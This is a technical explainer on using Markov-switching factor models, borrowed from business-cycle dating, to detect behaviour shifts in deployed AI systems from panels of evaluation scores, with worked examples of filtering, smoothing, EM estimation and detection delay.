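# Detecting Behaviour Shifts in Deployed AI Systems with Markov-Switching Factor Models

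## What is a behaviour shift, and why watch many metrics at once?

A behaviour shift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system responds to the same kinds of request. A chatbot that refused one harmless question in twenty last month and refuses one in ten this month has shifted, whether or not its developer announced a change. New model weights, a new safety filter, or a new system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation) can cause a shift. People outside the developer can usually see only the system's outputs, so they repeat the same tests and look for changes in the scores.

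Economists have a similar problem. Employment, production, incomes and sales tend to fall together in a recession, but each series is noisy, and nobody observes the recession directly. One of their tools is the Markov-switching factor model, which summarises many time series by a few common factors and estimates, at each date, the probability that the series have moved into a different regime. It is an open question whether the model could do the same for an AI system's test scores, and how soon. Xie (2026) supports the analogy in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, arguing that changes in refusals, calibration or unsafe responses after deployment are better viewed as regime changes than as isolated errors.

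### The metric panel

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on top of a large language model (a program that learns from text to write replies). Every night the company puts the assistant through the same battery of 100 tests, and each test yields one score. Here are four of the hundred, with invented numbers:

| Metric | Usual average | Night-to-night standard deviation | Average after an update |
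|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (harmless requests declined) | 6.0% | 1.0 points | 6.5% |
| Sycophancy (correct answers dropped when the user objects) | 20.0% | 2.0 points | 21.0% |
| Coding pass rate | 71.0% | 1.6 points | 70.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 1.2 points | 82.4% |

An evaluation round is one run of the whole battery. N is the number of metrics, T is the number of rounds so far, and x_t is the list of N scores from round t. The metric panel is the full record of these scores. After a year of nightly runs, the company has N = 100 and T = 365, so its panel contains 36,500 scores.

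The scores are correlated. On some nights the assistant is more cautious across the board, perhaps because the battery happened to draw more borderline prompts. Refusals then go up and the coding pass rate falls, since a refusal to write code counts as a failure. Caution is a factor, which is an unobserved quantity that moves many metrics at once. A metric's loading is how strongly it responds to the factor. If the refusal rate has a loading of +0.8 and the coding pass rate a loading of −0.6, in percentage points per unit of caution, then on a night when caution is one unit above normal, the expected refusal rate rises from 6.0% to 6.8% and the expected pass rate falls from 71.0% to 70.4%. If the observed refusal rate is 7.1%, the remaining 0.3 points are the idiosyncratic error, the part of a metric that the factors do not account for.

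A regime is a period in which the loadings and the average scores stay the same. Caution can rise and fall every night within one regime. A new regime means new averages, as in the last column of the table, or new loadings. For example, if the coding loading went from −0.6 to −1.5, the same amount of caution would reduce working code far more. *Estimation and Inference for High Dimensional Factor Model with Regime Switching* (Urga and Wang, 2023) defines regimes by the loadings alone. Its reason is economic (a factor may matter more to some series in a contraction than in an expansion), but the definition also applies to AI systems.

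### How long a regime lasts

The model treats the regime as hidden and lets it switch at random between rounds according to a Markov chain, which means the chance of each regime in the next round depends only on the current regime. With two regimes, two numbers define the chain. Hamaker and Berkhout (2026), in *Markov-switching autoregressive model*, call them staying probabilities. Each is the chance p that a system now in a given regime will still be in it next round. The transition probability, the chance of moving to the other regime, is 1 − p.

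A regime lasts at least one round, and with staying probability p it then continues as if it had just begun. Its average length L therefore satisfies L = 1 + pL, which gives L = 1/(1 − p). A staying probability of 0.95 means 20 rounds on average, and 0.8 means 5. Hamaker and Berkhout also plot a chain in which one state has a staying probability of 0.95 and the other only 0.1, so the second state lasts 1.1 rounds on average. In a panel of AI scores, such a short state would look more like a glitch, such as a server problem, than a behaviour shift.

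Regime lengths vary widely around their average. At p = 0.95, about 23% of regimes end within five rounds and about 5% last more than sixty.

statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models* gives expected durations of about 4.1 quarters for a US recession and 10.4 for an expansion, which correspond to staying probabilities of 0.75 and 0.90. The staying probability depends on the testing schedule as well as the system, so an assistant whose behaviour changes about every three months would need a value near 0.99 with nightly rounds and 0.9995 with hourly ones.

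### Small movements in many metrics

In the invented table, the update moves every metric by half its standard deviation. Suppose it does so to all hundred.

The simplest approach is to check each metric separately. A common rule raises an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations from its usual average, which for normally distributed noise happens by chance 0.27% of the time. On one metric, that means about one false alarm a year. On a hundred independent metrics, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm on a given night is 1 − 0.9973^100, or 24%, so the company gets a false alarm about every four nights. To return to one a year, it must widen the limits to about 4.2 standard deviations. With limits that wide, even if the shift displaces all hundred metrics, the chance that any of them crosses its limit on a given night is only about 1%, and the average wait for an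 alarm is about ninety nights.

To combine the metrics, we express each score as a number of standard deviations from its usual average, flip the sign of the metrics that the update pushes down, and take the mean of all hundred. Independent errors mostly cancel, so this mean has a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1. The shift in the mean is still 0.5, which is now five standard deviations, so the original three-deviation limit has a 98% chance of triggering the alarm on the first night. In general, a shift of δ standard deviations in each of N independent metrics becomes a shift of δ√N standard deviations in their mean.

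This comparison favours pooling because it assumes we know the direction in which each metric moves. Without the signs, a plain average can cancel out a real shift. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) gives an example from a single benchmark. When two small open models, Llama and Qwen, were updated to newer versions, results changed reliably on 21% and 28% of the test items, respectively. Many items improved and many got worse, and the gain in overall accuracy was only the net difference.

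The comparison also assumes that the errors are independent. In a real battery, nights like the cautious one above make them correlated, and a naive sum would give a false alarm on each one. The factors describe how the metrics ordinarily move together, so a monitor that has estimated them can compare each night with that pattern.

Finally, the comparison has all hundred metrics move. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated what happens when fewer do. They took 100 independent streams of data, shifted some of them upwards by one standard deviation, and set every detection rule to produce a false alarm about once in 5,000 rounds. One rule watches each stream separately and reacts to the most extreme. Another adds up the evidence from all of them. A compromise rule also adds up, but discounts weak evidence on the assumption that only about a tenth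 of the streams have changed. The average delays, in rounds, were:

| Streams that shift, out of 100 | Watch each separately | Pool all | Pool, assuming a tenth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When only one of a hundred streams changes, pooling takes twice as long to detect the change as running a separate alarm on each stream, because the sum includes ninety-nine streams of pure noise. The two approaches are equally fast when about three streams change, and pooling is faster when more do. So a model that looks for common movement is better than separate alarms only if a typical update to an AI system moves a fair number of metrics together.

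### Delay against false alarms

The detection delay is the number of rounds from the last round before a change to the alarm, so the shortest possible delay is 1. This report follows the convention in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025). A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed.

No monitor can minimise both detection delay and false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, which is too little to spot by eye. They apply CUSUM, a procedure that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have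 caught the change much sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay is better than it looks from this one run. For CUSUM, once false alarms are rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length (the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes). Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed number of rounds to the delay. The size of the shift matters more. In Moen's bound for a change in a single average, halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay.

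Researchers count false alarms in different ways, and a detection delay means little unless we know which one was used. A monitor with an average run length of 5,000 rounds will eventually raise a false alarm. Moen sets a stricter target by capping the probability of ever raising one, which requires a threshold that rises as the data accumulate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed stretch of conversation and tunes each detector on streams without a change, so that the share with an alarm stays below a set level. It then counts a detection only if the alarm comes within 33 turns of the change.

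Many dashboards have no such control. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that an ordinary significance test loses its error guarantee when it is rerun at every step. If a 5% test runs on fresh data each night, the chance of at least one false alarm on a single metric passes 50% after fourteen nights. *Who Drifted* also describes a kind of error that no threshold can prevent. Another language model often does the scoring, and if that judge changes, the scores can fall and set off an alarm even though the product hasn't changed.

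### Rounds and calendar time

Statisticians count detection delay in rounds of testing, but operators care about hours or days, which also depend on the interval between rounds and how long scoring takes. If the alarm comes with the d-th round after the change, rounds are h apart and scoring takes s, the delay is between (d − 1)h + s and dh + s, depending on when in the interval the change happened. With weekly testing and three days of human grading, an alarm from the second round comes 10 to 17 days after the change. With hourly testing and ten minutes of automatic grading, it comes after 70 to 130 minutes.

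How often a model is tested depends largely on cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve their models) for more than four months. Each check needs only a few dozen tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, so the method costs $0.14 a year, against $332 for an alternative that uses questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. The cheaper method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token. It can reveal that something changed, but it does not measure refusals or sycophancy. A battery of a hundred behavioural tests will rarely be run every hour.

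Publication lags can delay detection more than anything else. In *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, Chauvet and Piger apply a Markov-switching factor model to four monthly US series: payroll employment, industrial production, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. They released the June 2026 figure in their 3 August update, so the earliest possible alarm for June would have come about five weeks after the month ended.

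The time between false alarms also depends on how often a company tests. An average run length of 5,000 rounds is nearly fourteen years of nightly tests but only seven months of hourly ones, so a company that tests more often must raise its threshold to keep false alarms as infrequent.

### From business cycles to AI

The model comes from the dating of business cycles, and moving into or out of recession is still the standard example of a regime change, as in Hamilton's (2016) survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*. Urga and Wang adapt the model to large panels. They show that when the number of series is large enough and all of them switch together, a single observation after the turning point can identify the new regime. This is the main reason to consider the model for AI monitoring, where adding another metric is often easier than waiting for another round of data.

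As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a Markov-switching factor model to a deployed AI system. Parts of the approach exist separately. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracts factors from AI benchmark scores, but it compares many models rather than following one system over time. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits a switching model with 40 underlying dimensions to the course of a language model's reasoning, so its regimes are phases within a chain of thought. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* monitors several metrics over time, but with a separate detector on each. Xie's article, the closest in spirit, proposes sequential alarms on a monitored score but includes no experiment.

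The nearest thing to a test uses a hidden Markov model, which has switching regimes but no factors. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning and coding tasks, each series in a single conversation, and modelled the successes and failures. For Claude's reasoning tasks, they chose a model with three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The probability of staying in the same state from one task to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so a state lasted roughly 16 to 45 tasks. The evidence for these states is thin. Three states predicted the held-out tasks only marginally better than one (a log score of −72.2 against −72.4), and a single state predicted best for two of the four combinations of model and task type.

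## How does the model turn evaluation scores into a probability of change?

Economists built the model's two parts, regimes and factors, separately and began to join them in the 1990s.

### From one series to many

The model takes its regimes from *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989). An autoregression predicts a series from its own past, and Hamilton let its parameters change with a hidden Markov chain. An algorithm infers from the series alone whether and when the parameters changed. In postwar US gross national product, Hamilton found a recurring shift from positive to negative growth, with a typical recession permanently lowering the level of output by about 3%. Hamilton suggested that these shifts could serve as an objective criterion for recessions.

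A model of a single series can't capture comovement, which is half of what economists had long meant by a business cycle. Burns and Mitchell, who had compared the turning points of hundreds of series, defined the cycle in 1946 as many activities expanding at about the same time and later contracting at about the same time. This definition includes both comovement and separate phases. By the early 1990s, economists had dynamic factor models for comovement and Hamilton's model for phases. Diebold and Rudebusch returned to the 1946 definition and tried to combine the two models in *Measuring Business Cycles*, a 1994 working paper that became a journal article in 1996. Kim published a practical way to estimate such combinations in 1994. Chauvet applied it to a few economic series in 1998 and got recession dates very close to the official ones.

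Most of these early models keep the loadings fixed and let the factor's average switch. In a recession, the common factor is lower on average, but each series responds to it as before. The equivalent for an AI system would be an update that makes the assistant more cautious on average and changes nothing else.

A change of that kind is hard to detect quickly, however many metrics there are. Suppose caution varies from night to night with a standard deviation of one unit, and an update raises its average by one unit. A cautious night in the old regime then looks like an ordinary night in the new one. Extra metrics help measure each night's caution more precisely, but even a perfect measurement of one unit above the old average favours the new regime by only 1.65 to 1. Urga and Wang make the general point that if only the factor's mean switches, a large number of series is not enough to identify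 the regime. Extra metrics do help when the loadings switch, because that changes which metrics move together.

Kim's method can let the loadings switch too, but it finds the parameters by numerical search. The number of parameters grows with the number of series, so in a large panel the search becomes very slow and may not converge. Liu and Chen proposed a faster algorithm for large panels in 2016, but proved its accuracy only when the true regimes are known. Urga and Wang developed theory for large panels with hidden regimes and switching loadings, and *Modelling Large Dimensional Datasets with Markov Switching Factor Models* (Barigozzi and Massacci, 2024) later did the same. Of these methods, only the last two suit a panel of a hundred AI metrics.

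### The equations

In regime j, the model for one round of scores is

x_t = Λ_j f_t + e_t.

The scores in x_t are now measured from their averages, and f_t holds that night's factor values. Each regime j has its own table of loadings, Λ_j, with one row per metric and one column per factor, and e_t lists the idiosyncratic errors. We observe only x_t.

Since nobody observes the factors, the model recognises a regime by the pattern of variances and covariances that its loadings produce. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance matrix of the scores is

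Σ_j = Λ_jΛ_j′ + σ²I.

The first term gives the covariance of any two metrics, which is the product of their loadings when there is one factor. The second term adds the error variance σ² to each metric's variance but doesn't change the covariances.

Take the refusal rate and the coding pass rate from the invented panel, with loadings of +0.8 and −0.6 on caution. Their covariance is 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48. If an update changes the coding loading to −1.5, the covariance becomes −1.20. The correlation between the two metrics goes from −0.30 to −0.57, and the standard deviation of the pass rate rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points. Neither average has moved. (These figures give each metric its own error variance, 0.36 for refusals and 2.20 for coding, to match the earlier table. Urga and Wang describe this variant as well as the simpler one with a single σ².)

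The next step is to compare tonight's scores with each regime's pattern. The likelihood of the scores in regime j is the height of a normal distribution with covariance Σ_j at the point x_t:

L_j = (2π)^(−N/2) |Σ_j|^(−1/2) exp(−½ x_t′Σ_j⁻¹x_t).

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Suppose refusals are 1.5 points above average tonight and the pass rate is 4 points below. A pass rate that far below average is unusual under the old loadings and less so under the new ones, and the ratio is about 4 to 1 in favour of the new regime. If both metrics are exactly at their averages, the ratio is 1.14 to 1 in favour of the old regime, which is almost no evidence.

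A change in loadings is therefore visible only on nights when the factor is away from zero. In Urga and Wang's simulations, the estimated regime probabilities were noticeably worse when the factor with switching loadings often passed close to zero than when it stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. An evaluation battery that uses the same mild prompts every night might have a similar problem, because it would rarely put the assistant in situations where the new loadings matter.

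This equation leaves out changes in the averages, which are what most people would expect from an update. Barigozzi and Massacci add them in an extension:

x_t = α_j + Λ_j f_t + e_t,

where α_j is the list of average scores in regime j. The difficulty is that we cannot subtract each regime's average before we know which rounds belong to it. Barigozzi and Massacci therefore subtract the overall average and let the rest appear as an extra factor. Suppose the average refusal rate is 6.0% in the old regime and 6.5% in the new one, and the old regime covers 80% of the rounds. The overall average is 6.1%, so the refusal rate is 0.1 points too low throughout the old regime and 0.4 points too high throughout the new one. A factor that takes one value in each regime reproduces this exactly. (They count two such factors, one per regime, but with two regimes each is the negative of the other, so there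 is really only one.)

### The filter

The filter goes through the panel one round at a time and computes the filtered probability, which is the probability of the new regime given only the data so far. Let π be the filtered probability after the previous round, q the chance of entering the new regime between two rounds, and p the chance of staying in it.

Before tonight's scores arrive, the filter predicts the probability that the system is in the new regime. This is pπ + q(1 − π), where the first term covers the case in which the system was already there and stayed, and the second the case in which it has just entered. When the scores arrive, the filter reweights this prediction by their likelihood under each regime. The simplest way to do this is to convert the predicted probability to odds (the probability divided by one minus itself), multiply by the likelihood ratio, and convert back.

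Suppose q is 0.02, p is 0.95 and π is 0.01. In each of the next two rounds, the scores are 50 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one.

For the first round, the predicted probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.029. The odds are about 0.030, and multiplying them by 50 gives odds of 1.51, or a filtered probability of 0.60. For the second round, the predicted probability is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.58. The odds are 1.38, and multiplying them by 50 gives odds of 69, or a filtered probability of 0.99.

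Behaviour changes are rare, so the filter starts from a low probability of change, and even strong evidence in the first round leaves doubt. The filter starts the second round from 0.58, so the same evidence is nearly conclusive.

The prediction step also keeps the filter responsive to new evidence. With q = 0.02, the predicted probability can never fall below 0.02, even after a thousand uneventful nights, so one round with evidence of 50 to 1 will always bring the filtered probability to at least 0.50. If the calculation assumed a fixed regime, the probability would move closer to zero with each uneventful night, and raising it again would take a long run of contrary evidence. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its running total to zero.

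The predicted probability also has an upper limit of 0.95, so a single round that favours the old regime by 50 to 1 lowers the filtered probability from 1 to 0.28. An operator who sees the probability fall sharply after one unusual night should not conclude that the problem has gone away.

The choice of q affects the detection delay, much as an alarm threshold does. For the assistant that changes about every three months, hourly testing means a 0.0005 chance per round of a switch in either direction. If the probability of the new regime starts near zero and each round's scores favour that regime by 50 to 1, the filtered probability rises to 0.02, then 0.56, then 0.98. It therefore takes three rounds to reach a level that the nightly example reached in two. Three hours is still much sooner than two nights, if each hourly round is as informative as a nightly one.

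The transition probability can vary. Diebold and Rudebusch describe a version in which it depends on observed variables, because a recession may become more likely to end the longer it lasts. An AI monitor could use the release calendar. If the company knows that its supplier is replacing the model tonight, it might set q to 0.5 for that round, and a single round at 50 to 1 would then give a filtered probability of 0.98. This doesn't help with unannounced changes, which an outside monitor most needs to catch.

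### The smoother

Scores from later rounds can also change the estimate for earlier ones. After the second round in the example, the filtered probability of 0.60 for the first round looks too low. If the system is in the new regime in round 2, either it was already there in round 1 and stayed, or it switched from the old regime between the rounds. Before round 2's scores are taken into account, the first history has a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and the second 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008, so the first is about seventy times as likely.

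The smoother does this calculation for the whole panel, working backwards from the latest round. For each regime j it computes

smoothed_t(j) = filtered_t(j) × Σ_k p_jk × smoothed_(t+1)(k) / predicted_(t+1)(k),

where the sum runs over the regimes k that the system might be in next, and p_jk is the chance of moving from j to k. If later data have made regime k more probable in round t + 1 than the filter predicted, the fraction is above one, and every regime that often leads to k gets some of the credit. For round 1 of the example, the formula gives

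0.60 × (0.95 × 0.986/0.579 + 0.05 × 0.014/0.421) = 0.97.

Here are the probabilities of the new regime for all the rounds, including the one before the evidence began:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, before the round's scores | – | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Filtered, with the round's scores | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Smoothed, with all scores up to round 2 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

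Round 0 has a smoothed probability of 0.32, although its own scores showed no sign of a change. The filter had assigned a 1% chance to the system already being in the new regime at round 0 and a 2% chance to a switch just afterwards. Once the later rounds confirm that a change happened, the probability is split between these two explanations, and the earlier one gets about a third.

The filtered and smoothed probabilities are the same in the latest round because there are no later data for the smoother to use. Chauvet and Piger call their monthly recession probabilities "smoothed", but the newest figure is in effect a filtered one and can change as data for later months arrive.

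### An alarm now, a date later

An alarm has to use the filtered probability, because the smoothed probability depends on scores from later rounds. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor in the example raises its alarm in round 2. The smoothed probability for round 1 is 0.97, but it can't be calculated until round 2's scores come in, so the monitor could not have used it to raise the alarm a round earlier. Any claim about detection delay that relies on smoothed probabilities is therefore too optimistic.

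Hindsight can also get in through the parameters. If we estimate the loadings from the full year and then run the filter from January, the January probabilities depend on what happened in December. Urga and Wang took care to avoid this when they tested their method on US data. For each month they estimated the parameters from the data up to the month before, and only then computed the filtered probability for the month itself. They declared a recession when the probability first rose above 0.8 and an expansion when it first fell below 0.2. Using two thresholds keeps a probability that hovers around one value from switching the alarm on and off. (They did use revised economic figures rather than the ones available at the time. Evaluation scores have less of this problem unless someone regrades them.)

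After an alarm, the smoothed probability is better for finding out what happened. The company can use it to decide which conversations to review and which release to suspect. In the example, the change most probably came between rounds 0 and 1, but the smoothed probability for round 0 is 0.32, so the company should also check the release before round 0.

A compromise between the two is to wait a round or two before deciding about a given night, since one more round can make an uncertain case fairly clear. Suppose the filtered probability for that night has just reached 0.60. It rises to 0.97 if the next round favours the new regime by 50 to 1, and drops to 0.10 if the next round favours the old regime by the same ratio.

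Waiting longer adds much less when the rounds are this informative. A third round at 50 to 1 would only raise the first night's probability from 0.97 to 0.99. With weak evidence, say 2 to 1 per round, a longer wait would be worthwhile. In either case, each round of waiting delays detection by one round. An operator could also act in stages, for example by ordering an extra evaluation round at a probability of 0.6 and rolling back the update at 0.95.

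Urga and Wang's simulations give some idea of how much the neighbouring rounds contribute. They compared smoothed probabilities with ones that treat every round's regime as an independent draw, using 100 series and 300 rounds. Both versions reacted at once to a switch, but the independent version produced more and sharper false spikes, many of which smoothing removed. The comparison didn't include the filter alone, which uses earlier rounds but not later ones. Its false spikes would probably fall between those of the two versions.

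### Learning the parameters

The filter and the smoother both need the loadings, the error variance and the transition probabilities, which are unknown at the start. These parameters would be easy to estimate if we knew the regime of each round, but we need the parameters to infer the regimes. The EM algorithm therefore alternates between inferring the regimes and estimating the parameters.

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters. In the expectation step, it runs the filter and the smoother with the current guess to get a smoothed probability for each regime in each round. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates the parameters, using those probabilities as weights. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

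In Urga and Wang's version, the M-step starts by computing a weighted covariance matrix for each regime:

S_j = Σ_t w_tj x_t x_t′ / Σ_t w_tj,

where w_tj is the smoothed probability of regime j in round t. A night with a probability of 0.97 for the new regime counts as 97% of a night in the new regime's matrix and 3% of a night in the old one's. The algorithm then takes the principal components of S_j, which are the directions in which the weighted scores vary most. The strongest ones, suitably scaled, become the new loadings for that regime.

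Principal components work well here because a factor that is weak in each metric can be strong across the panel. Suppose a hundred metrics each have variance one and a loading of 0.5 on a single factor. The factor accounts for only a quarter of each metric's variance. But the variance along the factor's direction is 100 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 25.75, compared with 0.75 in every direction orthogonal to it, so even a rough estimate of the covariance matrix will reveal the factor.

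The transition probabilities are estimated by counting moves between regimes. If the smoothed probabilities add up to 300 rounds in the old regime and 6 moves out of it, the new estimate of q is 6/300 = 0.02. The counts are usually not whole numbers, because most of these moves are uncertain.

This version is fast because it ignores any link between tonight's factor values and last night's. If the model accounted for caution persisting from one night to the next, the likelihood of tonight's scores would depend on the whole history of regimes. With two regimes and a year of nightly rounds, there are 2^365 possible histories, or about 10^110. Without that link, the algorithm needs only a few probabilities for each round. Urga and Wang argue that ignoring the link loses little in a large panel, since a hundred scores are enough to measure tonight's factors well. The estimates remain valid in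 large samples even if the factors do persist.

EM can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run it from many random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. In simulations with a regime pattern copied from the US business cycle, Urga and Wang normally needed five starts, but they needed thirty to get good results in all 1,000 datasets. Starting from known dates can also help. Urga and Wang used the official recession dates for their test on real US data, and a company could use the dates of past model updates.

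The algorithm separates the rounds into regimes with different loadings and numbers the regimes arbitrarily. A high probability of regime 2 means that the panel now resembles the rounds in that regime. Someone still has to look at the scores to decide whether the assistant has become worse, better or merely different.

### Estimating the factors first

Urga and Wang's algorithm requires the number of factors in each regime as an input. Barigozzi and Massacci avoid this requirement by using the fact that a factor model with two regimes looks like a model with one regime and more factors.

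Suppose caution is the only factor, and an update changes its loadings. If a method doesn't allow for regimes, the panel appears to have two factors. One varies only before the update and the other only after it, and each is zero the rest of the time. In general, a model with r₁ factors in one regime and r₂ in the other is equivalent to an ordinary factor model with r₁ + r₂ factors.

Barigozzi and Massacci therefore first apply principal components to the whole panel, ignoring regimes, to get the r₁ + r₂ combined factors. They then hold these factors fixed and estimate everything else with EM. The filter measures how well each regime's loadings explain tonight's scores, given the factor values. The M-step regresses the scores on the factors, again using the smoothed probabilities as weights. Every update has an explicit formula, whereas Urga and Wang's M-step needs a small extra loop to make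 the loadings and σ² consistent.

The method needs only the total number of factors, which statisticians already have several ways to estimate. But its results are harder to interpret, because the estimated loadings for one regime are generally a mixture of the true loadings of both. If the regimes have different numbers of factors and we don't know how many each has, we cannot separate out each regime's loadings. This matters little to a company that only wants an alarm. If the company also wants to know whether caution now reduces working code more than it did before, Urga and Wang's separate loadings for each regime are more useful.

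Urga and Wang's algorithm needs the number of factors to be known, which Barigozzi and Massacci present as a limitation of the approach, but the 2023 version of Urga and Wang's paper also gives a criterion for choosing the number of factors and regimes. The criterion is the average log-likelihood minus a penalty for each regime. The penalty has to account for the same equivalence, since one regime with three factors fits the data about as well as two regimes, one with two factors and the other with one. In one form of the criterion, the penalty for a regime with r factors is g^(1/r), where g is a small number that shrinks as the panel grows. With g = 0.01, the penalty is 0.215 for the single regime with three factors and 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 for the two regimes together, so the two regimes score higher.

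A model with two regimes might raise a false alarm by detecting a second regime in data that has only one. Barigozzi and Massacci checked this by fitting their two-regime model to simulated data with a single regime, and the algorithm gave one regime a probability of almost one throughout. They have no formal test for the number of regimes in a large panel and leave it to future work. When the data contain three regimes and the model allows two, they argue that the algorithm finds the split that raises the likelihood most and absorbs the remaining regime into extra factors. A company whose supplier updates the AI model every month would soon have data with more than two regimes.

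Both methods compute the likelihood as if the idiosyncratic errors were uncorrelated, although their theory allows weak dependence. They also need enough rounds from each regime to estimate its parameters. Urga and Wang's result about recognising a new regime from a single round depends on these conditions.

### Scores in a grid

Many evaluation batteries have more structure than a single list of scores. A company might run the same 100 tests in 20 languages, or for several groups of users, and each round then produces a table of 2,000 scores. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov-switching dynamic matrix factor model for the high-dimensional matrix time series*, extend the model to data of this kind. Their equation for regime j is

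Y_t = R_j F_t C_j′ + E_t,

where Y_t is the table of scores, F_t is a small table of factors and E_t is a table of errors. R_j contains loadings for the rows (the tests) and C_j loadings for the columns (the languages).

Keeping the scores in a table of tests by languages mainly reduces the number of parameters. If we put all 2,000 scores in one long list and use four factors, each regime has 8,000 loadings. With a two-by-two table of factors, it has 100 × 2 for the tests and 20 × 2 for the languages, or 240 in total. The loadings can also show where a shift occurred. If an update changes how the assistant behaves in Swahili on all the tests, the change appears in the Swahili row of C_j.

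The model assumes that each score's loading is built from a test part and a language part. An update that affects one test in one language, such as medical refusals in Swahili, doesn't fit this pattern. Most of the change would end up in the errors and would hardly affect the regime probability. A separate alarm on that one score would be more likely to catch it.

Yuan and colleagues also let tonight's factors depend on last night's, a dependence Urga and Wang chose to ignore. They follow Kim in keeping the number of regime histories manageable by merging them after each round into one summary per regime. They tested the method on simulated data and on international trade flows, with exporting countries as rows and importing countries as columns.

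## How soon could it raise the alarm in theory?

In theory, the alarm can come after one evaluation round if there are many metrics and the update changes the scores in a way that variation in the old factors could not produce. If the update only moves the assistant along a factor that already varies from night to night, extra metrics hardly help, and the alarm takes around ten rounds.

These figures come from measuring evidence in nats. The number of nats is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a round whose data are 50 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one supplies 3.9 nats. Likelihood ratios from successive rounds multiply, so their nats add up.

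Suppose the chance of a change is 1% per round, and the company raises the alarm when the filtered probability reaches 0.8. The odds of the new regime start at 1 to 99 and have to reach 4 to 1, a 396-fold increase, or about 6 nats. The information per round is the average evidence for the new regime, in nats, that each round adds after the change. Dividing 6 by this number gives a rough detection delay in rounds.

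### Why one round can be enough

Urga and Wang prove that as the number of metrics, N, grows, the estimated probability of the true regime approaches one in any round, including the first round after a change. The error shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/N. Their theorem covers the smoothed probability, which can't be used for an alarm because it depends on data from later rounds, but the first step of their proof establishes the same result for the filtered probability, which doesn't. With only a few metrics, a single new round isn't conclusive, however many past rounds are available.

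Suppose each of a hundred metrics has an error standard deviation of one and a loading of 0.5 on caution. An update raises the loading to 0.8 for half of the metrics and lowers it to 0.2 for the other half. On a night when caution is one unit above average, the new regime predicts scores 0.8 above average in the first half and 0.2 above average in the second. The old loadings are all equal, so the closest fit they allow is 0.5 above average for every metric. Each metric then differs from that fit by 0.3, and these gaps are the evidence of a change. Under the old regime, they could arise only if all hundred errors happened to follow the same pattern, up in the first half and down in the second.

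For normal errors with variance σ², a gap of g in one metric is worth g²/(2σ²) nats. Here that is 0.045 nats per metric, which nobody would notice in a single score. Over a hundred metrics it comes to 4.5 nats, or odds of 90 to 1, and over a thousand it would be 45. In general,

evidence from round t ≈ ‖u_t‖² / (2σ²),

where u_t is the part of the new pattern Λ_new f_t that no combination of the old loadings can reproduce, and ‖u_t‖² is the sum of its squares over all the metrics. Luck in the errors adds to this or subtracts from it, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of N. In the example its standard deviation is 3 nats with a hundred metrics and 9.5 with a thousand.

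The theorem depends on an identification condition. There must be a constant C such that

‖u_t‖² / N ≥ C > 0 in every round.

The unexplained part per metric must not become negligible as the panel grows. If an update affects three metrics, adding ninety-seven unaffected ones leaves ‖u_t‖² unchanged, and the theorem doesn't apply. The affected metrics must also switch in the same round.

The theorem also requires each regime to cover a lasting share of the rounds, because the panel supplies the loadings for both. The guarantee therefore applies only to recognising a regime that the panel already contains, and a new regime needs a different approach. The errors can be at most weakly correlated. For the probabilities to be right in all rounds at once, rather than in any given one, N has to grow fast enough relative to T, and it may have to grow faster than T if extreme values are common. This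 should matter less for pass rates, which can't go below 0% or above 100%.

### Nights that reveal little

In the example, the evidence is proportional to the square of caution:

| Caution, in units above or below average | Nats from 100 metrics | Nats from 1,000 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 2 | 18 | 180 |

Adding metrics makes uninformative nights rarer but never eliminates them, because both sets of loadings predict the same scores when caution is exactly average. If caution is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the expected evidence is below 6 nats on 75% of nights with a hundred metrics, 28% with a thousand and 9% with ten thousand. With a hundred metrics, the total evidence passes 6 nats within two rounds about half the time and within three rounds about 72% of the time.

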